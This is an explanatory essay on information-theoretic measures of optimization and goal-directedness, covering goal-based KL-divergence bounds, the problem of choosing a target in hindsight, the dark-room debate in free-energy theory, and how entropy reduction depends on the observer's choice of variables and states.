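The target q is the first argument of the divergence, so the loss is infinite if the policy can never produce one of the outcomes the target includes. When only one outcome counts as success, D(q||p_x) is log2(1/s), where s is the chance of success from state x. The person who looks at the coin has a loss of zero, and one who places the second coin at random has a loss of 1 bit.

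Keeping this loss low requires a reasonable chance of success from every starting state, which a good overall success rate doesn't guarantee. A person who always places the second coin heads up also succeeds half the time overall, but never when the hidden coin shows tails. The loss in that state is infinite, so the average loss is infinite too.

We then compare the policy with a *blurred* version of itself, which takes each action just as often but ignores the starting state. If a sighted person places the coin heads up half the time, the blurred version tosses it. The mutual information I(X;A) is the average, over starting states, of the KL divergence of the policy's action probabilities from those of its blurred version.

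The proof is short for a policy that meets the target exactly from every state. Let b_x be the distribution of outcomes from state x under the blurred policy. Since p_x equals q, the blurred policy's loss is the average of D(p_x||b_x). We get p_x and b_x by feeding two different sets of action probabilities into the same environment. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, says that this cannot make the two sets easier to tell apart than they were to begin with. Therefore

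L(blurred) ≤ I(X;A)

The blurred policy is blind, so its loss is at least that of the best blind policy. Therefore, if the best blind policy has a loss of n bits, a policy that always meets the target must have at least n bits of information about the starting state. In the simplest case, the coin, the loss and the information are both 1 bit.

The bound can also account for partial knowledge. Suppose a machine has three equally likely faults, and each of three repairs cures a different two of them. An engineer who picks a repair at random cures any given fault with probability 2/3. The loss is log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits, the lowest of any blind policy. An engineer who always cures the fault must therefore have at least 0.58 bits of information about it. Identifying the fault completely would take 1.58 bits, but this isn't necessary, because choosing at random between the two repairs that work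 gives an I(X;A) of exactly log2(3/2).

Most policies miss the target now and then, and for them the theorem needs a correction. The difference between the two losses is an average of log(p_x/b_x), but now the weights come from q while the divergence D(p_x||b_x) uses weights from p_x. The mismatch is small when the policy's loss is small. Working through the proof for a blind baseline gives

L(blurred) − L ≤ I(X;A) + 2√(L × I(X;A)) + m√(L/2)

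where m is ln(1/p) for the rarest starting state. This formula uses natural logarithms, so its quantities are in *nats*, each worth 1.44 bits. Without the last two terms, the formula would have the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because a policy's advantage over a blind one could be no larger than I(X;A). The last two terms vanish when the loss is zero, but because they depend on its square root, they shrink slowly. The fellow also gives a sharper variant to show that the correction isn't merely the product of a crude step in the proof.

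### Going out in the rain

In the fellow's main example, an agent has to go outside to complete a task. It rains with probability 1/2. The agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay home. It succeeds only if it goes out suitably equipped for the weather.

An agent that knows nothing about the weather can do no better than flip a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. That gives it an even chance of success in either kind of weather, for a loss of ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. Suppose another agent succeeds 99 percent of the time in both rain and dry weather. Its loss is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. The inequality above then implies that it has at least 0.49 nats (0.71 bits) of information about the weather. The true minimum is 0.92 bits, for an agent that always goes out and misjudges the weather one time in a hundred.

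Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives no useful lower bound on I(X;A) in this case. The weather has 1 bit of entropy. When the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, the outcome, success or failure, has 0.08 bits, so the agent has reduced entropy by 0.92 bits. But an agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, which reduces entropy by the full bit without any information. The theorem therefore implies only that I(X;A) is at least 0.92 − 1 = −0.08 bits, which is already guaranteed because mutual information is never negative.

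The table compares the two lower bounds with the least information that would actually do, in bits.

| Success rate in each kind of weather | Bound from entropy | Bound from the goal | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.47 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 99% | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 99.99% | −0.001 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a 90 percent success rate, the correction subtracts more than half of the information the goal-based bound should have shown. Still, any positive value proves that the agent isn't blind.

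The entropy bound does badly here because the agent can stay at home, an option that the successful agent need never use. If we lock the agent out of the house, so that it must go out with or without an umbrella, no blind policy can reduce entropy. An agent that always takes the umbrella, for example, succeeds only when it rains, so the outcome is exactly as uncertain as the weather. The entropy bound for the agent with the 99 percent success rate then rises from −0.08 bits to 0.92, which is the exact answer. The goal-based bound stays at 0.71 bits, since staying at home never helped with the task.

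Real environments usually contain an option like staying at home. A blind policy can often make the outcome certain by breaking the machine, switching it off or locking the door, and each of these raises the blind term. These actions don't affect a goal-based bound unless they serve the goal. A goal-based bound also applies when the goal is a spread of outcomes, such as the poker player's mix of calls and folds, where reducing entropy a lot would be a mistake.

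### Finding the best blind policy

To use the bound without knowing how often the policy takes each action, an observer has to find the lowest loss that a blind policy can achieve. This is easy in the umbrella example, but with many states and actions it can require solving a complicated system of equations. The fellow shows that a simple procedure can get as close to this minimum as one likes.

Start by giving every action the same probability. For a goal with a single successful outcome, each round then updates the probabilities by the rule

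new probability of a = old probability of a × average over x of s(x,a)/s(x)

where s(x,a) is the chance that action a succeeds from state x, and s(x) is the chance that the current random mixture of actions succeeds from x. Actions that succeed where the mixture usually fails gain the most. The loss never rises from one round to the next. With n possible actions, after t rounds it is within ln(n)/t nats of the lowest possible. The procedure requires that from every starting state, at least one action has some chance of producing each outcome the target includes. It isn't new, as the fellow points out. It belongs to the same family as the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, which astronomers use to sharpen blurred images.

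Suppose a program has to label pictures, half of them of cats and half of dogs. It can answer "cat", answer "dog" or keep an existing label, which is right 90 percent of the time for either animal. A blind program starts with probability 1/3 on each option and succeeds 63 percent of the time. "Cat" and "dog" are each right for half the pictures, so the first round multiplies their probabilities by 0.5/0.63, or 0.79. It multiplies the probability of keeping the label by 0.9/0.63, or 1.42. After ten rounds, the program keeps the existing label 99.4 percent of the time. It approaches the best blind policy, which always keeps the label and has a loss of log2(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits.

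A program that labels every picture correctly must therefore have at least 0.15 bits of information about the picture. It actually has 1 bit, because it can't rely on a label that is sometimes wrong and has to tell cats from dogs by itself. The estimate is low because a blind program can use information that somebody else has already put into the labels. Comparing the program with its own blurred version gives the correct figure, since the blurred version answers "cat" or "dog" at random and so has a loss of 1 bit. An observer who can count how often the program gives each answer should use this comparison, while one who sees only the results has to use the 0.15-bit estimate.

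The baseline can also have some information of its own. Suppose everybody can see a weather forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, and we want to know what an agent that is always suitably dressed has learned from other sources. The best policy based on the forecast alone takes an umbrella on 80 percent of the days with rain forecast and on 20 percent of the others. Its loss is 0.72 bits, so the agent must have at least 0.72 bits of information beyond the forecast. (A sensible person with only the forecast would simply follow it every day and be right more often, but would have an infinite loss because they would always fail on days when the forecast was wrong.)

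The same procedure works if some actions are forbidden, which suggests a different kind of test. The fellow imagines an agent that reliably solves a Rubik's cube. Somebody then stops it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so an agent that understood the cube would need at most three times as many moves. If it now solves the cube only one time in ten, it understood less than its earlier success suggested.

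### What the observer has to supply

To apply the goal-based theorem, an observer must know how likely each starting state is and how each action affects the chances of each outcome. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem also requires knowing the effects of each action, to find the best blind reduction. Beyond that, it requires only the entropy before and after the action, whereas the loss in the goal-based theorem depends on how often the policy produces each outcome from each starting state. Estimating the loss therefore takes more data, especially if some starting states are rare. Neither theorem requires knowing how the policy works inside.

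Applying the goal-based theorem also requires specifying a target. Suppose an observer on the ring road tests the controller that always delivers to depot 5, using depot 1 as the target. The controller never succeeds, so its loss is infinite and the theorem gives no lower bound on its information. If the observer uses depot 5 as the target, the controller's loss is zero. The best blind policy, which sends each parcel a random number of stops, has a loss of 3 bits, so by the theorem the controller uses at least 3 bits of information. This bound holds whether or not anybody wants parcels at depot 5, but the observer had to choose depot 5 as the target to find it.

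## Do target-based measures assume the goal they were meant to reveal?

Like the goal-based theorem, every measure that registers direction needs the observer to supply a target, whether that is a distribution, a goal set, a ranking or a utility function. The score measures how well the process did by that target, but because the observer supplied it, we can't infer from the score whether the process was pursuing that target, a different one or none.

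Target-based measures are a problem for anyone who wants to find out what an unfamiliar process is aiming at, since they would need to know the goal before they could measure progress toward it. Altair openly acknowledges this in the introductory draft, calling the ordering of states an "input parameter". Altair rules no ordering out, because for any ordering we can imagine a process that moves the state up it. Altair also avoids calling it a *preference* ordering, which would suggest that some agent has the ranking in mind, because no agent does when, for example, a probe rolls into a crater.

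The worry predates attempts to measure optimization in bits. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to give purpose a place in the scientific study of behaviour. They relied on negative feedback, in which an object's behaviour depends on how far it is from a specific goal. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that it is hard to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A thermostat that holds a room at 35°C has an error of 15 degrees if its goal is 20°C, but none if its goal is 35°C. C. A. Mace had argued in 1935 that one can plausibly select whatever state results as the goal.

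### Choosing the target afterwards

The controller that always delivers to depot 5 scores 0 bits if the goal is the recipient's address, depot 1. If we instead choose depot 5 as the goal after seeing where the parcels go, the same controller scores log2(8) = 3 bits, as many as the controller that always delivers to the correct address.

We can work out the most that anyone could gain by choosing the target in hindsight. Let the score of a process with outcome distribution p, under a target distribution q, be

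score = Σ p(x) × log2(q(x)/p0(x))

An outcome earns one bit if it is twice as likely under the target as by default, and loses one bit if it is half as likely. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the logarithm splits the score into two parts:

score = Σ p(x) × log2(p(x)/p0(x)) − Σ p(x) × log2(p(x)/q(x)) = D(p||p0) − D(p||q)

Only the second part, D(p||q), depends on the target q. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, so the score is at most D(p||p0). We reach that maximum by setting q = p, which means claiming that the process was aiming for exactly the distribution it produced.

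When the default is uniform, as it was for the courier, D(p||p0) equals the entropy reduction, so the entropy reduction is the score a process gets under the target that best fits its results in hindsight.

The table gives the scores in bits for three choices of target. The first two targets put probability 1/2 on the named depot and 1/14 on each of the others.

| What happens to the parcel | Target: depot 1 | Target: depot 5 | Target chosen to fit the result |
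|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves it | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0 |
| The sloppy courier takes it | 0.60 | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| It always goes to depot 1 | 2.00 | −0.81 | 3.00 |
| It always goes to depot 5 | −0.81 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The last column equals the entropy reduction. The two reliable controllers swap scores when the target changes, and they tie only if we give each its own target.

When the default isn't uniform, the hindsight score and the entropy reduction can be very different. By default, the parcel in depot 5 has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of staying there and otherwise ends up in depot 1. A van that always takes it to depot 1 gets a hindsight score of 10 bits, and a guard who makes sure it stays in depot 5 gets 0.001 bits, although both reduce entropy by 0.01 bits. The hindsight score therefore distinguishes surprising results from expected ones, but not good results from bad ones. The van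 would score 10 bits even if the parcel belonged in depot 5 and the driver was stealing it.

Garrabrant's measure can't exceed D(p||p0) either, because it takes the smallest departure from the default among a set of distributions that always includes the process's own, p. If we choose the utilities afterwards and set u(x) = log2(p(x)/p0(x)), the closest distribution in that set is p itself, so the score equals D(p||p0). The controller that delivers to depot 5 with probability 7/8 scores −0.11 bits by the recipient's wishes, but 2.11 bits by utilities chosen this way.

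### One parcel, or twenty coin flips

These calculations assume that we know the whole outcome distribution, which partly protects against choosing a target to fit the result. If the sorting machine leaves parcels at random, p is uniform, and no choice of target can give the machine a positive score. But an observer who sees only one parcel can put whichever depot it reaches at the top of the ranking and credit the machine with 3 bits of optimization power.

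Altair discusses this paradox in a companion essay, *Draft: Detecting optimization*. If any ordering of states is allowed, we could claim that any system was strongly optimizing toward whatever state it reached last. The problem is worse for continuous quantities, where each exact state has a default probability of zero and the score would be infinite. (The opposite kind of trivial target does no harm. Every process always reaches the goal set that contains all outcomes, but its default probability is 1, so reaching it scores 0 bits.)

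Altair compares the paradox with a familiar one about coins. Every sequence of 20 flips is equally likely from a fair coin, but 20 heads in a row make us suspicious because we have another explanation in mind. Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads about once in a million tries, so after seeing them we should think the trick coin about a thousand times more likely than the fair one.

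We could invent a coin that always produces exactly the jumbled sequence we saw. But there are more than a million possible sequences, and before the flips we had no reason to expect this one. If we divide a probability of one in a thousand evenly among all such coins, each gets about one chance in a billion, and the fair coin remains about a thousand times more likely than the invented one.

Suppose we suspect that a controller is sending every parcel to the same one of eight depots, but we don't know which. The first parcel arrives at depot 5. This had a probability of 1/8 if parcels land at random, and also if there is a controller, since any depot could have been its target. The first parcel therefore isn't evidence either way. If the second parcel also arrives at depot 5, that is eight times as likely with a controller as without one. If someone had named depot 5 in advance, the first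 parcel would have been evidence too.

Which target we infer depends on how probable each candidate was beforehand. Altair suggests inferring goals by favouring targets that a short computer program can describe.

### A utility function for everything

Another suggestion, from an online discussion of optimization measures, is to infer a system's utilities from its typical behaviour. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, one could treat these ratios as the ball's utilities. The participant who suggested this added that measuring the ball's optimization against those utilities would be somewhat circular.

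The ratios give probabilities of 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16. If we use them as the target distribution, the ball's KL divergence from the target has to be zero. It would also have to be zero for a ball that usually ended up in the small hole, because that ball would have a different target.

The same argument is well known in discussions of expected utility. The researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature twitching on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that equals 1 if it does whatever it actually does in each situation. Shah concludes that we can't infer a goal just because some utility function fits. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but holds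 that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

One way to give the idea some content is to let the utilities depend only on the depot where the parcel ends up. A utility function that is highest at depot 5 then fits the controller that always delivers there. Another controller moves parcels from odd-numbered depots one stop forward and parcels from even-numbered depots one stop back, so it sends a parcel in depot 1 to depot 2, and one in depot 2 to depot 1. Since it could have sent either parcel anywhere on the ring, a utility function fits this controller only if depots 1 and 2 are each at least as good as every other depot. The same reasoning applies to the other six. The only utility functions that fit therefore assign all eight depots the same value, and every controller does equally well by them.

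So the restriction separates a controller with a plausible destination from one without, but the observer chose it, and it could be wrong. Somebody may have asked the second controller to swap the parcels of neighbouring depots, which is a valid goal even though it depends on where each parcel started.

### Grading and discovering

Altair's practical answer is that people who measure optimization usually already have a goal in mind. They want to know how best to achieve it, or they fear that some other process will get in the way. They don't worry about a process that optimizes for a random ordering. The recipient of the parcel also starts with a goal. The address was on the label before the controller did anything, so the recipient isn't choosing the target in hindsight and can grade the delivery without knowing what the controller was built to do.

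*Defining optimization*, another of Dovetail's reference pages, takes a similar view. Dovetail does not see the argument that a system was optimizing for exactly what happened as a serious challenge, but thinks a good definition should clear the matter up. The page also distinguishes a definition of an optimizing system from practical methods for deciding whether something meets it. Dovetail hopes such methods could reveal both a system's target and how strongly it optimizes.

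The reply is right about grading. An exam is not circular just because the teacher has an answer key. But exam marks are a poor guide to what a pupil was trying to do. A pupil who deliberately gets every true-or-false question wrong has to know the answers as well as the best pupil, but gets a lower mark than one who guesses. Similarly, the controller that always delivers to depot 5 is as reliable as a controller can be, but by Garrabrant's measure and the recipient's wishes it scores −0.19 bits, less than doing nothing. A low grade can mean that a process is weak or that it is good at something else, and anyone worried about a hostile process needs to know which.

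Using the measure to detect optimizers, as Yudkowsky hopes to, therefore requires guessing roughly what they want. An observer who ranks outcomes by speed and safety will notice that a Toyota Corolla is not an accident, but could fail to recognize the work of an optimizer that ranks outcomes very differently.

### Why not sit in the dark?

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had much the same argument about animals. According to Karl Friston's theory, from which active inference comes, living things act to avoid surprise. Strictly, they minimize *free energy*, which is an upper bound on surprise. The surprise of an observation is log2(1/q), where q is its probability under the creature's model of the world. Nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so critics ask why such a creature would not stay in one until it died.

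*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the question in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that a dark room minimizes the entropy of the creature's sensations, but the theory is about how surprising those sensations are under the creature's model. An animal that expects a rich, changing environment will find an empty dark room very surprising and leave.

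We can put numbers on this by treating the animal's expectations as the target distribution q and its average surprise as the cross-entropy H(p,q). Suppose the animal gives darkness a probability of 1/64 and divides the rest equally among four other kinds of surroundings. If it stays in the dark, the entropy of its surroundings is zero but its average surprise is log2(64) = 6 bits. If it divides its time equally among the other four, the entropy rises to 2 bits but the average surprise falls to 2.02 bits, so it should leave the dark.

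The animal's expectations determine which outcomes it steers toward. Friston points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) remarks that a bat might be content in the dark room. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) make the target explicit when they apply the same theory to decisions in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. They value a plan by how closely its likely outcomes match a distribution of desired outcomes, which they fix in advance and do not let the agent's observations change.

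In the dialogue, Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If creatures can have any model, the claim that they minimize surprise is true by definition. If they have no model beyond how often they receive each sensation, the claim has content, but it implies that they should sit in the dark.

Thornton illustrates the first half with four camera robots at a football match. All four minimize surprise and see a pink blob in the corner of the picture.

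- The first robot bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink a little unlikely and moves about to get a sharper view, crashing into a barrier.
- The second goes by the statistics of the image itself, sees nothing unusual in a blob, and does nothing.
- The third finds patches without texture improbable, and wanders around the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag in a back room.
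- The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston replies that natural selection, or the robots' designer, would choose among the models, because only one has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark, the philosopher, agrees that selection limits the choice but doubts that selection alone determines the model. Many animals live in the same wood, each adapted to it in its own way, and somebody has to specify a niche and a period of time before asking which model is best. Friston accepts that there is a tautology and says it is deliberate. He compares it to the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

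### Where the expectations come from

Later critics argue that the reply assumes the goal it should explain. Sun and Firestone (2020) compare it in *The Dark Room Problem* to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, Skinner said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone raise the same objection to the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. The same reasoning could explain that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still.

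*The Problems with Prediction* asks whether someone who has always been poor should turn down a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be unfamiliar. A defender of the theory can reply that the person has a deeper expectation of being fed, and so will accept the ticket. But if the person had refused it, the defender could have appealed to a deep expectation of staying poor, so the target is chosen afterwards, as with depot 5.

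Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the expectations that matter are optimistic, and that some of them are built into the body. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, which drives it to look for food. They argue that once we specify the organism and its niche, the theory makes definite predictions about how the organism will behave. In their view, ordinary explanations by desire are no less circular, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably.

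This reply works when there is separate evidence for the expectation. A physiologist can find out how much blood sugar an animal needs without watching whether it leaves dark rooms, and can then predict that it will leave when the level falls. That prediction could be false, so the explanation isn't circular.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone then take that evidence away by imagining a Homeostatic Room, where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. The room meets every expectation that a physiologist could list, yet people would probably still want to leave. To explain why, a defender of the theory has to add expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes. These count as optimistic only because the person wants those things, and an ascetic might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. Sun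 and Firestone conclude that the theory works here by "smuggling in desires". Van de Cruys and colleagues say such expectations could come from sources such as habit and what people learn from their parents and peers. Tracing that history would provide separate evidence, but it is far more work than measuring blood sugar.

*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) points out that the appeal to optimism fits the opposite behaviour equally well, because a creature that seeks out dark rooms would also expect to occupy its characteristic states. The paper still treats the original objection as easy to dismiss, because surprise is always relative to a model.

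Curiosity can explain why an agent would leave the dark room while relying less on particular preferences. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that wants to avoid surprise over the long run has to learn about the world first, even if that means more surprise for a while. They say this leads to testable predictions, for example about eye movements. But curiosity doesn't explain everything people leave a room for. Sun and Firestone mention replaying a favourite song, which teaches the listener little, and a dying patient's long-awaited trip, which comes too late to improve many predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people read poetry, and they describe the underlying principle as a framework for producing hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself. Klein thinks, in *What do predictive coders want?*,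 that the principle may avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world.

People can also expect outcomes they don't want. Sun and Firestone describe someone who is going out for the evening, predicts from experience that they will drink too much, and asks their friends to prevent it. If we took this person's expectations as the target, drinking too much would count as success, and the friends' help would count as interference.

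## Does entropy reduction avoid such assumptions?

Entropy reduction needs no target, ranking or utility function, but calculating an entropy requires first deciding what to look at and how to divide it into states. Both decisions affect the score. Given the dark room argument, someone might accept a measure that can't tell success from failure so as not to depend on anybody's wishes, but they would still have to make these decisions.

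### Which variables count

A process can reduce entropy only locally, so if an observer counted everything, no process would score above zero. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics are reversible and take distinct exact states to distinct exact states, so total entropy stays the same. At a coarser scale, where the motion is effectively random, total entropy can rise, and *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) shows that it has a strong tendency not to fall.

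Daniel C, a researcher who works on algorithmic thermodynamics, lists three ways to pay for a local reduction:

- **Heat.** The controller can release waste heat into its surroundings. At room temperature, removing 3 bits from the parcel's location costs at least 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- **Memory.** The controller can start with a blank memory, note where the parcel is, and then send it to depot 1. The parcel loses 3 bits of entropy and the memory gains 3.
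- **Existing knowledge.** The controller may already have a copy of the parcel's location. The parcel and the copy then have 3 bits of entropy between them, because either one reveals the other. Sending the parcel to depot 1 removes its 3 bits and leaves the copy as it was, so the total stays at 3 and nothing else has to change.

In the second case, an observer who counts only the parcel credits the controller with 3 bits of entropy reduction, one who counts only the memory gets −3, and one who counts both gets 0. None of these answers is more physically correct than the others. If the controller uses a van, the heat from the engine raises entropy by vastly more than 3 bits, so counting that heat would give every delivery a large negative score.

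We leave the exhaust out because nobody minds where its molecules go. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion from the example of a switch that saves the world but emits one photon of waste heat. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, optimization is possible only because our preferences divide the world into variables we care about and others that can absorb the entropy. Optimization would be futile for someone whose preferences were spread over every variable in a maximally disordered way.

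Choosing a variable assumes less than choosing a goal. The recipient and a thief want the parcel in different places, but both care where it is, and an observer can measure its location without siding with either. The observer has still used somebody's interests to choose which variable to measure.

Physicists met the same problem long ago. As Jaynes argued in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, a physical object has no entropy until someone chooses which quantities describe it. An experimenter can describe a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature and pressure, or by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. These choices give different entropies for the same crystal, and Jaynes considered it meaningless to ask which one is the entropy of the crystal. McGlynn (2025) restates the argument for physics teachers and finds that people have largely forgotten it.

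### How to count the states

After choosing to measure the parcel's location, the observer still has to divide the possible locations into states. The earlier formula for eight depots, H(p) = 3 − D(p||uniform), becomes H(p) = log2(n) − D(p||uniform) for n states. Entropy thus measures how close a distribution is to uniform over the chosen states, and which distribution is uniform depends on how the observer divides the locations.

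The table gives the entropy reductions, in bits, for four lists. In the last list, depot 1 has 16 shelves, every parcel there lands on a random shelf, and the observer counts each shelf as a separate state.

| How the observer lists the outcomes | Default entropy | Sloppy courier | Always depot 1 | Always depot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight depots | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Depots 1 to 4 separately, 5 to 8 as one area | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
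| Depot 1, or anywhere else | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Depot 1 split into 16 shelves | 3.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Sorting the outcomes into "depot 1" and "anywhere else" turns the courier's score from positive to negative, because a parcel that was probably in the wrong place now has an even chance of being in the right one, which is more uncertain. Counting each shelf in depot 1 as a separate state lets entropy reduction distinguish the two reliable controllers, but the measure gives the higher score to the one that always delivers to the wrong address. Depot 1 then accounts for 16 of the 23 states, so sending every parcel there counts as spreading them out.

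Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, trace a puzzle about gases to this kind of choice. Removing the partition between two gases raises the entropy if the gases are different and leaves it unchanged if they are identical. Whether to treat the particles as distinguishable depends on how finely the experiment can resolve them, so in their view one system has many entropies.

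Physics does offer a standard way to weigh the states. Ebtekar and Hutter give each state a weight π(x), its volume in the space of all possible positions and momenta, which the motion preserves. The entropy becomes

H(p) = Σ p(x) × log2(π(x)/p(x))

or minus the KL divergence from π. (The weights need not add up to 1.) This works well for engines and gases. For parcels, it would give a warm depot more weight than an otherwise identical cold one, which is no use to anyone waiting for a delivery.

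With continuous quantities, the choice of scale has a similar effect. Claude Shannon pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that the entropy of a continuous variable depends on the coordinates. If y is a function of x, then

H(y) = H(x) + average of log2|dy/dx|

Suppose vans on a 60-kilometre route normally travel at between 80 and 120 km/h, with each speed equally likely. Roadworks then hold them to between 20 and 40 km/h, again with each speed equally likely. The range of speeds has halved, so the entropy of the speed has fallen by 1 bit. But the journey used to take 30 to 45 minutes and now takes 90 to 180, and the entropy of the journey time has risen by 2.51 bits. Whether the roadworks made the vans more predictable therefore depends on whether we measure speed or journey time.

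Shannon was not troubled by this, because communication theory mostly uses differences between entropies, such as a signal's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the message is known. A change of coordinates alters both terms by the same amount. Entropy reduction is also a difference, but it compares the distributions before and after the process acts, and the correction, the average of log2|dy/dx|, is usually different for each. The two corrections cancel if the new scale stretches everything equally, as in a change from kilometres per hour to miles per hour, but not in a change from speed to time.

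An observer can also raise the score by adding variables that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the controller has a scratchpad of 1,000 random binary digits and sets them all to zero after each delivery. If the observer includes the scratchpad, the entropy reduction rises from 3 bits to 1,003. This doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because erasing the digits releases heat that the observer isn't counting. Requiring the simplest description of the system may not prevent this, because people can disagree about which description is simplest.

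The goal-set score doesn't have this problem. The default probability that the parcel is in depot 1 is 1/8 whether or not the observer lists the shelves and the scratchpad, so a correct delivery always scores 3 bits. A goal determines which differences the observer can ignore. Entropy reduction doesn't specify a goal, so the observer has to make that choice separately, an extra assumption that the measures it was supposed to improve on don't require.

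An observer could avoid the shelf problem by measuring against the default distribution instead of a uniform one. The score is then D(p||p0), which is 3 bits for both reliable controllers, with or without the shelves. But the score still rises with the scratchpad, and the observer now has to know the default distribution.

### What would have happened anyway

In its plain form, entropy reduction compares the system before and after the process acts, so it needs no account of what would have happened otherwise. This is an advantage, but the controller also gets credit for anything else that narrows the outcomes, such as the conveyor belt that carries every parcel to depot 3 anyway. To subtract the belt's share, the observer needs a default, as with the other measures.

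One objection is that constructing a default requires already knowing where the agent is. For example, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. To measure the friend's optimization power, we would compare the arrival with where random turns would have led. The visitor's beliefs don't provide that comparison. If they imagine the car turning left at the next junction, they still expect to reach the airport, because they assume that left must be the way. To make the comparison, they have to forget that there is a competent driver while remembering the car, the streets and the traffic. Only someone who already knows which part of the world is the driver can do that, so the measure can't be used to find agents, only to assess those already identified.

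The objection has less force when the observer didn't expect an optimizer, because what the observer expected beforehand can serve as the default. Suppose a walker climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of houses. The walker doesn't need to remove the builders from their earlier picture of the world, since it didn't include them.

The commenter who compared tacos in a desert with tacos in Berkeley objected more broadly that choosing the default already requires saying what makes a task difficult. Picking up a bottle of water is easy if the bottle is within reach and extremely hard if you must first build it from a uniform soup of particles, but the default reflects this difference only if the person who specified it already knew about the difference.

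An experiment like the one with the tidying robot can show what happens by default, by comparing the same messy room with and without the robot. This works well for a device that people can switch off, but measuring odds of 1 in 2,048 would take many trials, since only about five rooms in ten thousand would end up tidy without the robot. Some events also happen only once, so repeated trials aren't possible.

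The experimenter also has to decide what "without it" means. Suppose a parcel is known to start in depot 5, and a controller on the ring road sends it four stops on to depot 1. If removing the controller means that nobody moves the parcel, the parcel has no chance of reaching depot 1 and the score is infinite. This score measures what the controller contributed by acting at all. If something else picks the number of stops at random instead, the chance is 1/8 and the score is 3 bits, which measures what the controller contributed by choosing well.

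### Entropy without an observer

Measuring entropy reduction also requires choosing whose probabilities to use. An observer who saw the sorting machine drop the parcel in depot 6 knows where it started, so for that observer the van that takes it to depot 1 removes zero bits of entropy. For someone who wasn't watching, the van removes 3 bits.

Jaynes suggested a less psychological reading, in which entropy measures how much control an experimenter has over the exact state. If the machine scatters parcels evenly every time someone runs it, the 3 bits describe what happens over many runs, regardless of what anyone believes about a single run. But entropy in this sense still depends on which controls the experimenter has.

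Daniel C finds this dependence puzzling, because entropy is supposed to measure a system's capacity to do work. In a thought experiment, Maxwell's demon sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door, and it has to store what it learns. How much more it can sort depends on its free memory, and what we believe about its memory shouldn't change that. Ebtekar and Hutter describe a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. A calculation from the probabilities suggests that the robot can do about half a charge's worth of work, but it can actually do either a full charge's worth or none.

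Both therefore turn to *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer output x. Following the computer scientist Péter Gács, Ebtekar and Hutter define the *algorithmic entropy* of a single state as

S(x) = K(x) + log2(π(x))

where π(x) is again the state's physical volume. If all states have equal volume, only K(x) matters. A gas with every particle in one place has low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print the same position again and again.

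A single parcel is too small an example for this, since almost any program is longer than 3 bits. Listing the depots of a thousand parcels in order takes 3,000 bits, at 3 bits each. If the machine scatters the parcels at random, the shortest program that produces the list will almost always be about as long as the list. Fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter, because there are too few short programs to cover more. The ordinary entropy is also 3,000 bits.

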